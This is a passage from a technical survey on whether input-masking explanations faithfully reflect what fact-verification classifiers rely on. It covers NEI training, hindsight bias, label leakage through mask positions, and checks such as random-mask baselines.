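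On Berman and colleagues' easiest task, which had four groups, the classifier's accuracy was 99.1% on complete sequences and 98.4% under the soft masks. Rounding the same masks to fully visible or fully hidden reduced it to 76.4%. The weakened tokens may have been leaking information to the classifier, or the fully blank stretches may have confused it. To separate these explanations, the researchers cut out the visible stretches, classified each one without any blanks and averaged the results. Accuracy was 70.0%, so removing the blanks did not restore the accuracy lost to rounding. Cutting up a sequence also lowers accuracy somewhat, but leakage looks like the better explanation.

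They also found that scaling works only if a completely masked sequence gives all classes roughly equal probabilities. Their classifier averaged the vectors of all tokens and didn't meet this condition until they applied the mask a second time, just before averaging. The equivalent condition for a verifier is that it should predict NEI when the evidence is fully masked. Shah and colleagues' verifier did this for 91.6% of pairs.

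### Training the classifier on masked text

Hase and colleagues address this problem by training the classifier on masked text as well as complete text. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. For BERT on SNLI, this raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between ways of hiding words. Accuracy on complete text fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. On a version of FEVER without NEI, it was 89.7% with or without the masked copies.

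The explanations changed much more than the accuracy did. The table shows scores, in percentage points of probability, for the masks found by Hase and colleagues' best search method. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability from hiding the selected words, and sufficiency is the drop from hiding all the others.

| Dataset and score | Ordinary classifier | Trained on masked text |
|---|---|---|
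| SNLI, sufficiency (lower is better) | −1.7 | 14.2 |
| SNLI, comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| FEVER, sufficiency | −2.0 | −3.7 |
| FEVER, comprehensiveness | 37.7 | 24.1 |

On SNLI, the search found fragments that made the ordinary classifier more confident than the full text did. With the retrained classifier, even the best fragments left confidence 14 points lower than the full text did. Hase and colleagues conclude that good scores are easier to get when the input is unfamiliar to the classifier, because some combinations of words and blanks push confidence to an extreme.

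On FEVER, comprehensiveness fell by over a third after retraining. The blanks themselves may have caused that part of the original score. But the retrained classifier was also trained to give the original label when most of the text was missing, so it may have learned to rely on whichever words remained. In that case, the score fell because the retrained classifier uses the evidence differently, and the ordinary classifier may have depended on the hidden words as much as its score suggests.

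The main drawback of retraining on masked text is that it produces a different classifier, which may rely on different words even if it is equally accurate. Developers of a new verifier can avoid this problem by training it on masked text from the start and explaining the version they deploy. For a verifier already in use, a mask for the retrained copy is only indirect evidence of which words the original uses. Hase and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier proposals that train a second model just to evaluate explanations.

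The random masks used in training also differ from those a masker produces. Hase and colleagues tried using masks from real explanations in the last round of training, but this took a lot of computation. The scores sometimes stayed close to those of ordinary classifiers, which suggested that the resulting classifiers were less robust to masked text.

When a three-verdict verifier is trained on masked copies that have lost the decisive words but keep the label "supported", the training discourages the "not enough information" (NEI) verdict that a deletion masker needs. Hase and colleagues argue that keeping the label is reasonable because the best response to partly hidden text is a calibrated guess from what remains. But they never hide the claim, so when most of the evidence is gone, the classifier learns to guess from the claim. Labelling every masked copy NEI would be no better, because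 the verifier would learn to answer NEI whenever it sees blanks.

### NEI as a sensor for missing evidence

A deletion masker relies on the verifier to return NEI when decisive words are missing. How well this works depends on the NEI examples used to train the verifier. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained verifiers on scientific claims, varying only the evidence in the NEI examples, and tested them on 54 passages that two people had agreed were related to the claim but insufficient.

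| Evidence in the NEI training examples | NEI verdicts on the 54 passages |
|---|---|
| A fixed "no evidence" placeholder | 0% |
| Passages about something else | 21.6% |
| Passages from a cited paper that don't settle the claim | 67.9% |
| Insufficient passages that share many words with the claim | 69.1% |
| A balanced mixture of five kinds | 91.5% |

The verifier trained on placeholders recognised them perfectly, but its average probability of NEI on the 54 passages was only 0.013. After the same training, three different models, each run with five random seeds, never output NEI on larger test sets of related but insufficient evidence. A smaller experiment on FEVER gave the same result.

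Qwen2.5-7B, a large language model, recognised 96% of the 54 passages without training on the task, partly because it output NEI too often in general. Further training with placeholder examples reduced this to 1%.

The results of Qiu and colleagues suggest how a mask could mislead readers, although the study did not hide individual words. Suppose a verifier learned NEI from passages about other subjects, and it is given the claim "Eddie Vedder sings" with the invented evidence "Vedder is a singer from Illinois". Hiding "singer" leaves a sentence about the right person, so the verdict may still be "supported". Hiding "Vedder" leaves a sentence that could be about someone else, which may be enough to produce NEI. The smallest deletion mask would then hide only "Vedder". This would correctly identify what produces NEI, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the verifier ignores "singer".

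This risk is lower for Shah and colleagues' verifier, which learned NEI from sentences near the decisive one, than for one that learned it from random Wikipedia sentences.

### Which missing words do verifiers detect?

In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) cut whole sentences from the evidence, or optional parts of sentences such as dates, adverbs and subordinate clauses. They left no blanks, so the remaining text still read naturally. They gave the shortened evidence to verifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, using only claim-evidence pairs from FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC that all three had classified correctly before the cuts. People then judged whether the remaining evidence was sufficient.

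| Response of the three verifiers | Cases | Judged insufficient by people |
|---|---|---|
| All treat the evidence as insufficient | 1,000 | 972 |
| They disagree | 1,000 | 823 |
| All treat the evidence as sufficient | 1,000 | 430 |

When all three verifiers treated the evidence as insufficient after a cut, something important was almost always missing. Their agreement that the evidence was still sufficient was much less reliable, because people found it insufficient in 43% of those cases. People disagreed with the verifiers most often when a whole sentence had been cut, in 78% of such cases in HoVer and 60% in FEVER, compared with only about a quarter for cuts within sentences.

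Detection also depended on the kind of phrase removed. The verifiers detected 63% of the important cuts when the missing part was a date but only 21% when it was an adverbial modifier. Numbers were the second easiest and subordinate clauses the second hardest. Atanasova and colleagues deliberately made the three groups in the table equal in size, so the percentages are not everyday detection rates and are less useful than the ranking.

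With no evidence, the FEVER verifiers treated fewer than 4% of the claims in this test set as settled. They are therefore good at detecting absent evidence, but much worse at detecting that a relevant sentence lacks one necessary detail. On HoVer, BERT treated 36% of claims as settled without any evidence, RoBERTa 23% and ALBERT 14%.

Missing evidence remains difficult for newer systems. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no system in the second AVeriTeC shared task, a competition on real-world claims, scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

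### How a masker inherits blind spots

One of Atanasova and colleagues' examples is the claim that Richard Rutowski heavily revised the screenplay for *Natural Born Killers*. Without the word "heavily", the evidence no longer settles the claim. But if a verifier still outputs "supported" and its probability of NEI does not change, hiding "heavily" only adds to the masker's loss, through the sparsity penalty. The masker will instead learn to hide other words whose removal does produce NEI, perhaps "Rutowski" or "revised".

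The resulting mask correctly shows that this verifier does not need "heavily" to output "supported". But the verifier may still use the word, since it might output "refuted" if the evidence said "barely revised". A deletion mask tests only what happens when a word is absent, and a verifier that correctly compares two words when both are present can still fail to detect that one is missing.

Maskers can miss negations for another reason. If the evidence is "He has never sung", hiding "never" could change the verdict from "refuted" to "supported". This does not raise the probability of NEI, so training a masker only to produce NEI does not favour hiding the word, even though the verdict depends on it.

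Training on better NEI examples reduces these errors. Atanasova and colleagues added shortened evidence to the training data and labelled it NEI if two other verifiers classified it as insufficient. They also added complete evidence followed by a distracting sentence, keeping the original label, and the distracting sentence alone, labelled NEI. For RoBERTa on FEVER, this raised the F1 score from 59.1 to 69.6 on their test of missing evidence and from 88.7 to 89.2 on the ordinary test set.

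This partly solves the labelling problem in Hase and colleagues' remedy, because shortened evidence gets the label NEI only when two similar verifiers agree on it. But if both overlook a missing adverb, the example never enters the training data, so the verifiers' shared errors are likely to persist. A masker for an existing verifier does not benefit from this training unless the improved verifier replaces the old one.

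### Reliance on the claim's wording

A mask over the evidence also cannot show how much of a verdict depends on the claim. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on FEVER claims without evidence. It chose the right verdict 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always choosing the same one. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports 61.5% for RoBERTa without evidence and 88.9% with it. When "not enough info" (NEI) claims were left out, accuracy was 79.1% without evidence and 92.2% with it.

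Much of this comes from how annotators altered true claims to make false ones. In the training set, 83% of the uses of "did not" and 90% of the uses of "yet to" were in refuted claims. Knowledge of the world seems to matter less. Another claim-only classifier reached 57.3% with pretrained word embeddings and 54.1% with random ones, which contain no such knowledge.

Verifiers that do receive evidence can learn the same shortcuts. ESIM's accuracy fell from 80.8% on FEVER to 55.9% on the rewritten pairs in Schuster and colleagues' symmetric dataset, and BERT's fell from 86.2% to 58.3%. Guessing would give 50% on the rewritten pairs.

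This is compatible with Atanasova and colleagues' finding that FEVER verifiers nearly always output NEI when the evidence is missing, if the claim's wording affects the verdict only when some evidence is present. For example, a verifier might add up points and output "refuted" at four or more, and NEI otherwise. If "yet to" in the claim is worth three points and a decisive evidence word is worth two, the verifier outputs "refuted" only when both are present.

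| Claim | Evidence word | Points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| with "yet to" | visible | 5 | refuted |
| with "yet to" | hidden | 3 | NEI |
| reworded without "yet to" | visible | 2 | NEI |

The deletion mask would contain the evidence word, and the verifier would return NEI when given the claim alone, so it would appear to rely on the evidence. Only rewording the claim reveals that "yet to" contributed more. If a phrase in the claim contributes four points or more, no evidence mask can produce NEI. This may explain some of the 8.4% of pairs that kept their verdict when Shah and colleagues hid all the evidence.

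Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, looked for reliance on the claim inside the model. They trained language models on FEVER to read the evidence, then the claim, and then output a verdict. A simple classifier also predicted the verdict from the model's internal vectors, averaged over the evidence, the claim or the whole input. In a second test, they kept the claim but swapped the evidence. These are the results for a model trained from scratch:

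| Vectors averaged over | Correct verdicts | Follows the new evidence | Keeps the old verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole input | 99.0% | 97.2% | 1.4% |
| claim | 98.4% | 96.0% | 2.2% |
| evidence | 44.0% | 39.0% | 32.0% |

The swaps suggest that the scores near 99% do not come from exploiting the claim's wording, contrary to what Ananthula and Kumarappan conclude. The claim did not change in that test, so a prediction based on its wording would have kept the old verdict, but predictions did so only about 2% of the time.

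The order of the text better explains why the evidence vectors do badly. In models of this type, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The evidence comes before the claim, so its vectors contain nothing about the claim they would need to be judged against, while vectors at the claim can contain information about both. A pretrained GPT-2, whose scores with the claim visible were about 84%, reportedly had a stronger tendency to stick with the original verdict, so it may rely partly on the claim.

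In either case, as with Claim-Dissector's token scores, testing which words matter requires changing the claim or the evidence at the input.

### A practical check

Several tests that need little compute can show whether a deletion mask changes the classifier's label because of the words it hides or only because it leaves blanks. The table gives invented results for two masks that each hide three words and change the label from "supported" to "not enough information" (NEI).

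| Test | Mask A | Mask B |
|---|---|---|
| The mask with the usual placeholder | NEI | NEI |
| 100 random masks of the same size | 6% NEI | 71% NEI |
| The same words hidden by an attention mask | NEI | supported |
| The same words deleted | NEI | supported |
| The claim without evidence | NEI | NEI |
| A natural sentence without the decisive fact | NEI | supported |

Mask A passes every test, but Mask B works only with the usual placeholder, and most random masks work just as well. With Mask B, the verifier is therefore probably responding to the blanks themselves rather than to the loss of the particular words they replace.

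The random masks should hide similar types of words and use the same placeholder as the mask under test. Their average score shows how a typical set of blanks affects the verdict. Comparing a method with the best random mask is a much harder test, because it shows whether the method finds better masks than random search does with the same amount of computation. In Hase and colleagues' experiments on FEVER, the best of about 1,000 random masks reached a comprehensiveness of 32.5, close to LIME's 33.9.

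At least one of the other ways of hiding words should be one that wasn't used to train the masker, which may have learned to exploit its usual placeholder. If the verdict is NEI with that placeholder but "supported" with all three alternatives (the mask token, an attention mask and deletion), the mask probably depends on the placeholder. Disagreement among the alternatives is harder to interpret because each has its own side effects. For example, deleting "not" reverses a statement, whereas replacing it with a blank leaves it unclear whether the statement is negated.

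The claim-only run should come first. If the verdict is still "supported" with no evidence, there is no point in asking which evidence words produced it. A "not enough information" (NEI) verdict does not rule out reliance on the claim, so it also helps to remove phrases such as "yet to" from the claim without changing its meaning.

Natural rewrites take the most work because someone has to write or check them. For the Vedder sentence, "He is known for his powerful baritone vocals" could become "He is known for his powerful stage presence". This is a complete sentence about the same person but does not settle whether he sings, so a verifier that used the hidden words should output NEI. Contrastive evidence pairs, such as those in VitaminC, change the fact instead of removing it.

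A rewrite adds new words, which may themselves affect the verifier's output. Atanasova and colleagues chose to remove phrases instead of replacing them for this reason. Testing several rewrites of the same sentence makes it less likely that the result comes from the added words. If the verifier still outputs "supported" after "stage presence" replaces "vocals", it may treat any praise of a musician as evidence of singing, or it may have used "vocals" but be unable to detect that the fact is now missing. Changing the sentence to "He is known for his powerful drumming and has never sung" would help to tell these apart, since a verifier that uses the evidence about singing should then output "refuted".

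## Proofs and constructed tests in which a mask misleads

Nobody has a list of the words a real verifier uses, so researchers can't check its masks against one. They instead use small artificial tasks, where they can work out which inputs matter, and proofs about what a training objective rewards. In both, some masks meet their objective perfectly and still mislead, either because they omit inputs the classifier needed or because the choice of positions reveals the answer.

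### Counting eights and ones

De Cao and colleagues tested DiffMask, their sufficiency masker for frozen classifiers, on a counting task. A small network receives up to ten digits and a query of two digits, such as 8 and 1, and outputs whether the sequence contains more 8s than 1s. It gets over 99% of test sequences right. Its first stage processes each digit with the query, independently of the other digits, and its second stage reads the results in order. In a plot of the first stage's output, a straight line separated the queried digits from the others. The first stage therefore picks out the queried digits and the second stage counts them, so a correct explanation gives equal weight to every 8 and every 1.

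Suppose the sequence is 8 1 8 3 8.

| Visible digits | 8s | 1s | More 8s than 1s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 1 8 3 8 | 3 | 1 | yes |
| 8 _ _ _ _ | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 8 1 _ 3 _ | 1 | 1 | no |

The smallest mask that preserves the answer leaves one 8 visible, and the smallest mask that changes the answer hides two 8s. Both masks correctly show how the network responds to shortened sequences, but neither shows that the network also counted the 1.

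De Cao and colleagues call this problem *hindsight bias*. Once the answer is known, a search can find that most digits were dispensable, but the network could not identify those digits before counting them. They compared several methods with the correct explanation using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match and at most 0.69. Integrated gradients and an exact search for the smallest sufficient set both scored 0.27. Two methods that add noise to the input scored 0.24 and 0.18, and DiffMask scored 0.00.

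### What the masker can see

DiffMask has a small classifier for each layer of the frozen model. The classifier takes a token's embedding and the frozen model's vector for that token at that layer, and marks the token to be kept or hidden. DiffMask hides a token if any of the classifiers marks it as hidden, and replaces its embedding with a placeholder learned along with the classifiers. The masked text then goes through the frozen model again. Training reduces the number of visible tokens, while a learned multiplier keeps the output close to the original.

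This design explains the perfect score. After the network's first stage, the vector for a digit depends only on the digit and the query, so every 8 has the same vector and DiffMask gives each the same probability of being hidden. It can't keep one 8 and drop the others. It also can't drop all the 1s, because these vectors don't show whether the 1s outnumber the 8s in a given sequence. The only safe rule across thousands of sequences is to keep every 8 and every 1. When DiffMask uses only the embeddings, which don't yet include the query, it can't safely drop any digit, and it keeps them all.

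De Cao and colleagues attribute much of the protection against hindsight to *amortisation*, training one masker on many examples instead of optimising a mask for each. When they optimised a mask for a single sentence in a sentiment classifier, the method hid every internal vector at every layer, because it had learned a placeholder that produced the right output by itself. A placeholder shared by thousands of sentences can't do this when some are positive and others negative. The protection is weaker for a deletion mask, because the target is NEI for every pair and one placeholder that pushes towards NEI would work for all of them.

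But amortisation alone is probably not enough. The maskers in TokenMasker and VitaminC read the whole claim and all the evidence with their own networks. Given the digit task, such a masker could count the digits itself, find that there are more 8s and keep only one. Like the exact search, it would choose the mask with the answer already available, however many sequences it had trained on. DiffMask can't do this in the digit task because it has access to so little information.

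In a large model this restriction weakens with depth, because the vectors in higher layers contain information from the whole text. De Cao and colleagues also applied DiffMask to a 24-layer BERT that answers questions about a passage. One question asked where the Broncos, an American football team, had practised for the Super Bowl. The exact search kept only the answer, discarding even the question. DiffMask, averaged over the layers, kept the question, the word for practising in two sentences and the names that could have been answers. But in the higher layers it could hide more than 95% of the tokens and still nearly always preserve over 90% of the predictions.

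### Optimising a mask for each text

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, do without a masker. Their method, MaRC, starts afresh for each text and adjusts the mask by gradient descent on a frozen classifier. The loss has four parts:

- The visible words should give the class a high score.
- The hidden words, shown on their own, should give it a low score.
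- The mask should leave few words visible.
- Neighbouring words should have similar mask values, so that the rationale consists of phrases.

The requirement on the hidden words corrects some of the hindsight. In the sequence 8 1 8 3 8, showing only one 8 would leave two 8s and one 1 among the hidden digits, which would still give "yes", so MaRC would have to show at least two 8s. It would still hide the 1, because the 1 counts against the answer and showing it would make both scores worse.

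Brinner and Zarrieß trained BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative and compared the rationales with passages that people had marked. Average precision measures how well a method ranks the marked words above the others. The faithfulness scores are averages over rationales containing 5% to 95% of the words.

| Method | F1, human marks | Average precision | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
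|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.469 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Hiding words in turn | 0.432 | 0.448 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.380 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.428 | 0.439 | −0.015 | 0.728 |
| MaRC without the requirement on hidden words | 0.396 | 0.436 | 0.052 | 0.304 |

People had marked 31.4% of the words on average, so selecting every word would give an F1 score of about 0.48, slightly higher than any method in the table. Average precision is better evidence, since a random ranking would score only about 0.31. MaRC also found whole passages more often than the other methods did.

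MaRC scored clearly worse than Shapley value sampling on both faithfulness scores. Shapley value sampling adds words to an empty text in random order and records how much each one changes the output. Brinner and Zarrieß point out that this closely resembles how the scores are calculated.

These results show that you can get a reasonable rationale for a single text without training a masker. They don't show that a trained masker would do worse, because Brinner and Zarrieß compared MaRC only with other methods for explaining existing classifiers, none of which was a trained masker. For images, Dabkowski and Gal found that their trained masker produced better masks than optimising each mask separately.

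Optimising a mask also doesn't guarantee finding the smallest one. De Cao and colleagues ran their method separately on each sentence of up to 25 words and compared the results with an exact search. Their method found an optimal mask for only 33% of the sentences, compared with 9% for REINFORCE.

MaRC is also slow, taking two to three minutes per review. At two minutes per claim, the supported and refuted claims in FEVER's training set would take about 150 days, though probably less because evidence sentences are much shorter than reviews.

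### How a choice of positions can carry the verdict

A different failure can occur when the network that selects words is trained together with the one that classifies them. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* described how the first network could pass information to the second through word positions. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proved that the usual objective favours this.

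Suppose the claim is that the bridge is open, and every piece of evidence is two tokens long, either "Bridge open" or "Bridge closed". The selector reads both tokens and may show one of them to the predictor.

| Evidence | Honest selection | Position code | Verdict from the position code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge open | ___ open | Bridge ___ | supported |
| Bridge closed | ___ closed | ___ closed | refuted |

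With the position code, a visible first token means "supported" and a visible second token means "refuted", so the predictor can be right every time without using the words. The position code and the honest selection each show one token, so they have the same loss. But the selector could also show nothing for "supported" and only the second token for "refuted". This code is just as accurate and shows half a token on average, so any penalty on visible tokens gives it a lower loss than the honest selection.

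The general proof counts the available patterns. With *D* tokens, a mask can show either nothing or any single token, which gives *D* + 1 patterns. Jethani and colleagues conclude that if the input fully determines the label and there are no more labels than tokens, the best solution shows at most one token. An input of two tokens already has enough of these patterns to encode all three verdicts of a fact-verification task. If the labels are uncertain, each pattern can instead encode a different set of probabilities. Nine tokens with at most two visible give 46 patterns.

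*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines this formally. A selector leaks the label if, given the visible values, knowing that it selected them changes the probability of the label. If both kinds of evidence are equally common, "Bridge" alone leaves the probability of "supported" at 50%, but knowing that the selector above selected "Bridge" raises it to 100%.

### A predictor trained on random masks

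Jethani and colleagues propose a remedy, REAL-X, which trains the predictor on random selections instead of the selector's choices. Each feature has a 50% chance of being visible. The positions of the visible features then carry no information about the label, so the predictor can learn only from their values. In the bridge example, a selector trained using this predictor would have to show "open" or "closed", because "Bridge" alone would get a probability of 50%.

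EVAL-X trains a predictor in the same way but uses it only to test selections from other methods. An ordinary retraining test doesn't detect a position code, because a model trained on the masked inputs can learn the code too.

Jethani and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. The earlier methods L2X and INVASE train the selector and predictor together. So does BASE-X, which uses the same optimiser as REAL-X.

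| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, showing one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X classified images of the ten digits almost perfectly from one pixel each. Given the same pixels, EVAL-X was about as accurate as always guessing the most common digit. BASE-X encoded the label of some 1s and 7s by showing only a few pixels or none.

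The results on chest X-rays were similar. Under EVAL-X, L2X's accuracy at recognising an enlarged heart fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, which is close to guessing. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 images by whether the selected areas were sufficient for a diagnosis, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, ahead of BASE-X at 2.29. Their ranking measures plausibility, but it agrees with the accuracy test.

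The reliability of EVAL-X depends on how well it was trained on random subsets. For a task with 11 features, Jethani and colleagues checked it against 2,048 models, one for every possible subset. The scores differed only slightly, and REAL-X came first by both measures. The subsets of a long text are much harder to cover. If each of 40 tokens has a 50% chance of being visible, only about one random mask in 11 million shows four tokens or fewer, so a short rationale is still an unfamiliar input to a predictor trained this way.

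### When the deciding feature goes missing

Jethani and colleagues also proved that joint training can leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. In their example, a patient has chest pain. If the patient's level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, doctors should look at images of the heart. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector could show the predictor the heart images in the first case and the X-ray in the second, without ever showing the troponin level. The predictor can infer whether the level is abnormal from which image it receives, so the selector needs one fewer feature.

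One test used 11 random numbers as inputs. The label depended on one group of the first ten numbers if the eleventh was negative, and on another group otherwise. The eleventh number therefore mattered in every case. The table shows how often each method selected it.

| Task | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3% | 41.1% | 35.0% | 100% |
| 2 | 31.2% | 47.2% | 24.5% | 100% |
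| 3 | 61.5% | 37.6% | 27.2% | 100% |

The methods' own accuracy did not reveal the problem. On the first task, INVASE was right 71.3% of the time and REAL-X 70.1%. However, 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected on that task were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) extended the proof to any *switch feature*, meaning a feature that matters only through the range its value falls in. One example is a café whose profit depends on different drinks in warm and cold weather. The selector can leave out the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a blank means "warm". This loses no information and shortens the selection, so it scores better on the training objective than the correct explanation. The selector can do the same with whichever range is most common. If 60% of days are warm, it can leave out the temperature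 at least 60% of the time without losing accuracy.

The proof describes the best solution, which training may not find, but INVASE came close to it in practice. The eleventh number, the switch feature, is negative half the time, so by the proof, a method can miss it in 50% of cases. INVASE recognised it as important in only about 51% of cases, and L2X in about 58%. When Ellinson and colleagues added the switch to INVASE's selections by hand, the share of important features found rose from 83–90% to at least 99.8% on all three tasks, so the switch accounted for almost all of what INVASE had missed.

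Ellinson and colleagues' own method, also called Hide&Seek, trains the two networks together but fills each gap with a random value of the same feature from another example. A hidden temperature then looks like an ordinary temperature, so the predictor can't use the gap as a signal. They show that no such signal is possible with masks of zeros and ones if the random values also fit the visible ones. Their method draws each value independently and mixes it with the original through a soft mask, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply. Even so, it typically found the switch in 100% of cases, and in at least 99.4% when all the features were strongly correlated.

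A method that finds the switch can still select irrelevant features. On real data about credit-card customers, with labels generated by the same three rules, between 28% and 39% of the features Hide&Seek selected were irrelevant. Its F1 scores of 74, 81 and 71 were still higher than INVASE's (57, 74 and 62) and REAL-X's (62, 66 and 52).

The method would be harder to use on text, because filling a gap with a random word can introduce a new fact. Hase and colleagues got poor results even when they filled the gaps with plausible words from a language model.

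The way Ellinson and colleagues schedule the sparsity penalty might also help with evidence masks. They start with almost no penalty and increase it with the square of the training time, so the networks learn to predict before the penalty becomes strong. The average F1 score was 97 with this schedule, compared with 83 when the penalty grew linearly. De Cao and colleagues start with nearly every token visible, which already preserves the output, and call this fundamental for good convergence. The equivalent for a deletion masker would be to start with nearly everything hidden, so that the verdict is already NEI, and then restore words. This might have prevented the collapses in Shah and colleagues' experiments, which all ended with nothing hidden.

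### Encoding without joint training

Position codes don't require two networks that train together. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2024) tested 12 methods that score the inputs of an already trained network without training a selector, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP.

The tasks were logical formulas, each with a group of inputs that never affected the answer. The formula also determines which inputs are needed to explain an answer. If the answer is "true" only when two inputs are both 1, explaining a "true" takes both inputs, but explaining a "false" takes only one input that is 0. The smallest tasks had eight inputs and 256 possible cases. Schwenke and Atzmueller mainly analysed networks with 100% accuracy on test data, so a wrong explanation was unlikely to be due to a mistake by the network.

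They first checked whether an input that the answer required ever scored lower than an irrelevant one, and all 12 methods failed in some cases. They then hid the low-scoring inputs, trained a new network on what remained, and looked for cases in which the relevant inputs were identical after masking but the new network correctly gave different answers. The difference could come only from the irrelevant inputs, including which of them were visible. On simple tasks, integrated gradients and four other methods rarely produced such cases. On the most complex task, where the answer was "true" if exactly one of several conditions held, all the methods produced them.

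Schwenke and Atzmueller couldn't determine where the encoding comes from, but their results show that a new model can learn to infer the answer from a mask even if nobody trained the mask to encode it. High accuracy after retraining on masked evidence therefore only weakly supports the claim that the visible words were enough to determine the answer. The same applies to verifiers given words selected by TokenMasker, as in the experiments by Portelli and colleagues.

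### What carries over to a frozen verifier

A frozen verifier can't learn that a visible first token means "supported", so the proofs about joint training don't apply to it directly. But a masker can still search for sets of words that happen to make the verifier give the desired output.

Suppose a verifier outputs NEI whenever the first evidence token is blank, perhaps because every sentence in its training data began with a word. A deletion masker would soon learn to hide only the first token of every sentence, which would change every verdict with very little sparsity penalty. The learned masks would also beat random masks of the same size, which usually hide some other token. They would accurately reflect a quirk of the verifier but would not show how it reads complete sentences.

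Training a shared masker on many examples makes quirks of a single sentence hard to exploit, as Dabkowski and Gal argued for images, but the masker most easily learns a quirk that works on every sentence. Swapping masks between sentences of the same length can reveal such a quirk. If the positions chosen for one sentence change the verdict on another just as often as on the original, the choice can't depend much on the words.

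The risk grows if the masker has access to the correct verdict. *Don't be fooled* (2023) shows that when an explanation method uses the true label, a fraction of the features can predict better than the full set. With a frozen verifier, this improvement requires no position code, because the masker can hide whatever misled the verifier. This is another reason to train a sufficiency masker on the verifier's own output rather than on the correct verdict.

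The missing switch feature is a more serious problem, because it can occur even with a frozen verifier that reads complete sentences correctly. Suppose the claim is "The bridge opened before 1930" and the evidence is "The opening planned for 1927 was not postponed to 1934". The evidence means that the bridge opened in 1927, but without the word "not" it would mean 1934. Suppose also that the verifier treats a date on its own as the opening date.

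| Hidden words | Verdict |
|---|---|
| none | supported |
| all except "1927" | supported |
| "1927" | NEI |
| "not" | refuted |

The smallest sufficiency mask shows only "1927", and a smallest deletion mask hides only "1927". Neither includes "not", although removing that word reverses the verdict. If the evidence had said "was postponed to 1934", the sufficiency mask would have shown only "1934". The masker's choice of date therefore depends on "not", so the masker performs part of the verification that the rationale doesn't show.

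Training the verifier on randomly masked text, as Hase and colleagues suggest, could help for the same reason that REAL-X works. If the training data contained as many postponed openings as on-time ones, the verifier could not judge the claim from "1927" alone, and the masker would have to show more of the sentence. But the resulting mask would explain the retrained verifier, not the original.

For the original verifier, a check that takes less computation is to keep the rationale visible and repeatedly restore a random half of the other words. If the rationale contained only "1927", about 12 in 100 trials would restore "postponed" and "1934" but leave "not" hidden, changing the verdict to "refuted". This would never happen if "not" were also in the rationale. This check comes closer to the strict sufficiency that Ignatiev and colleagues define, and it takes only 100 runs of the verifier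 per claim.
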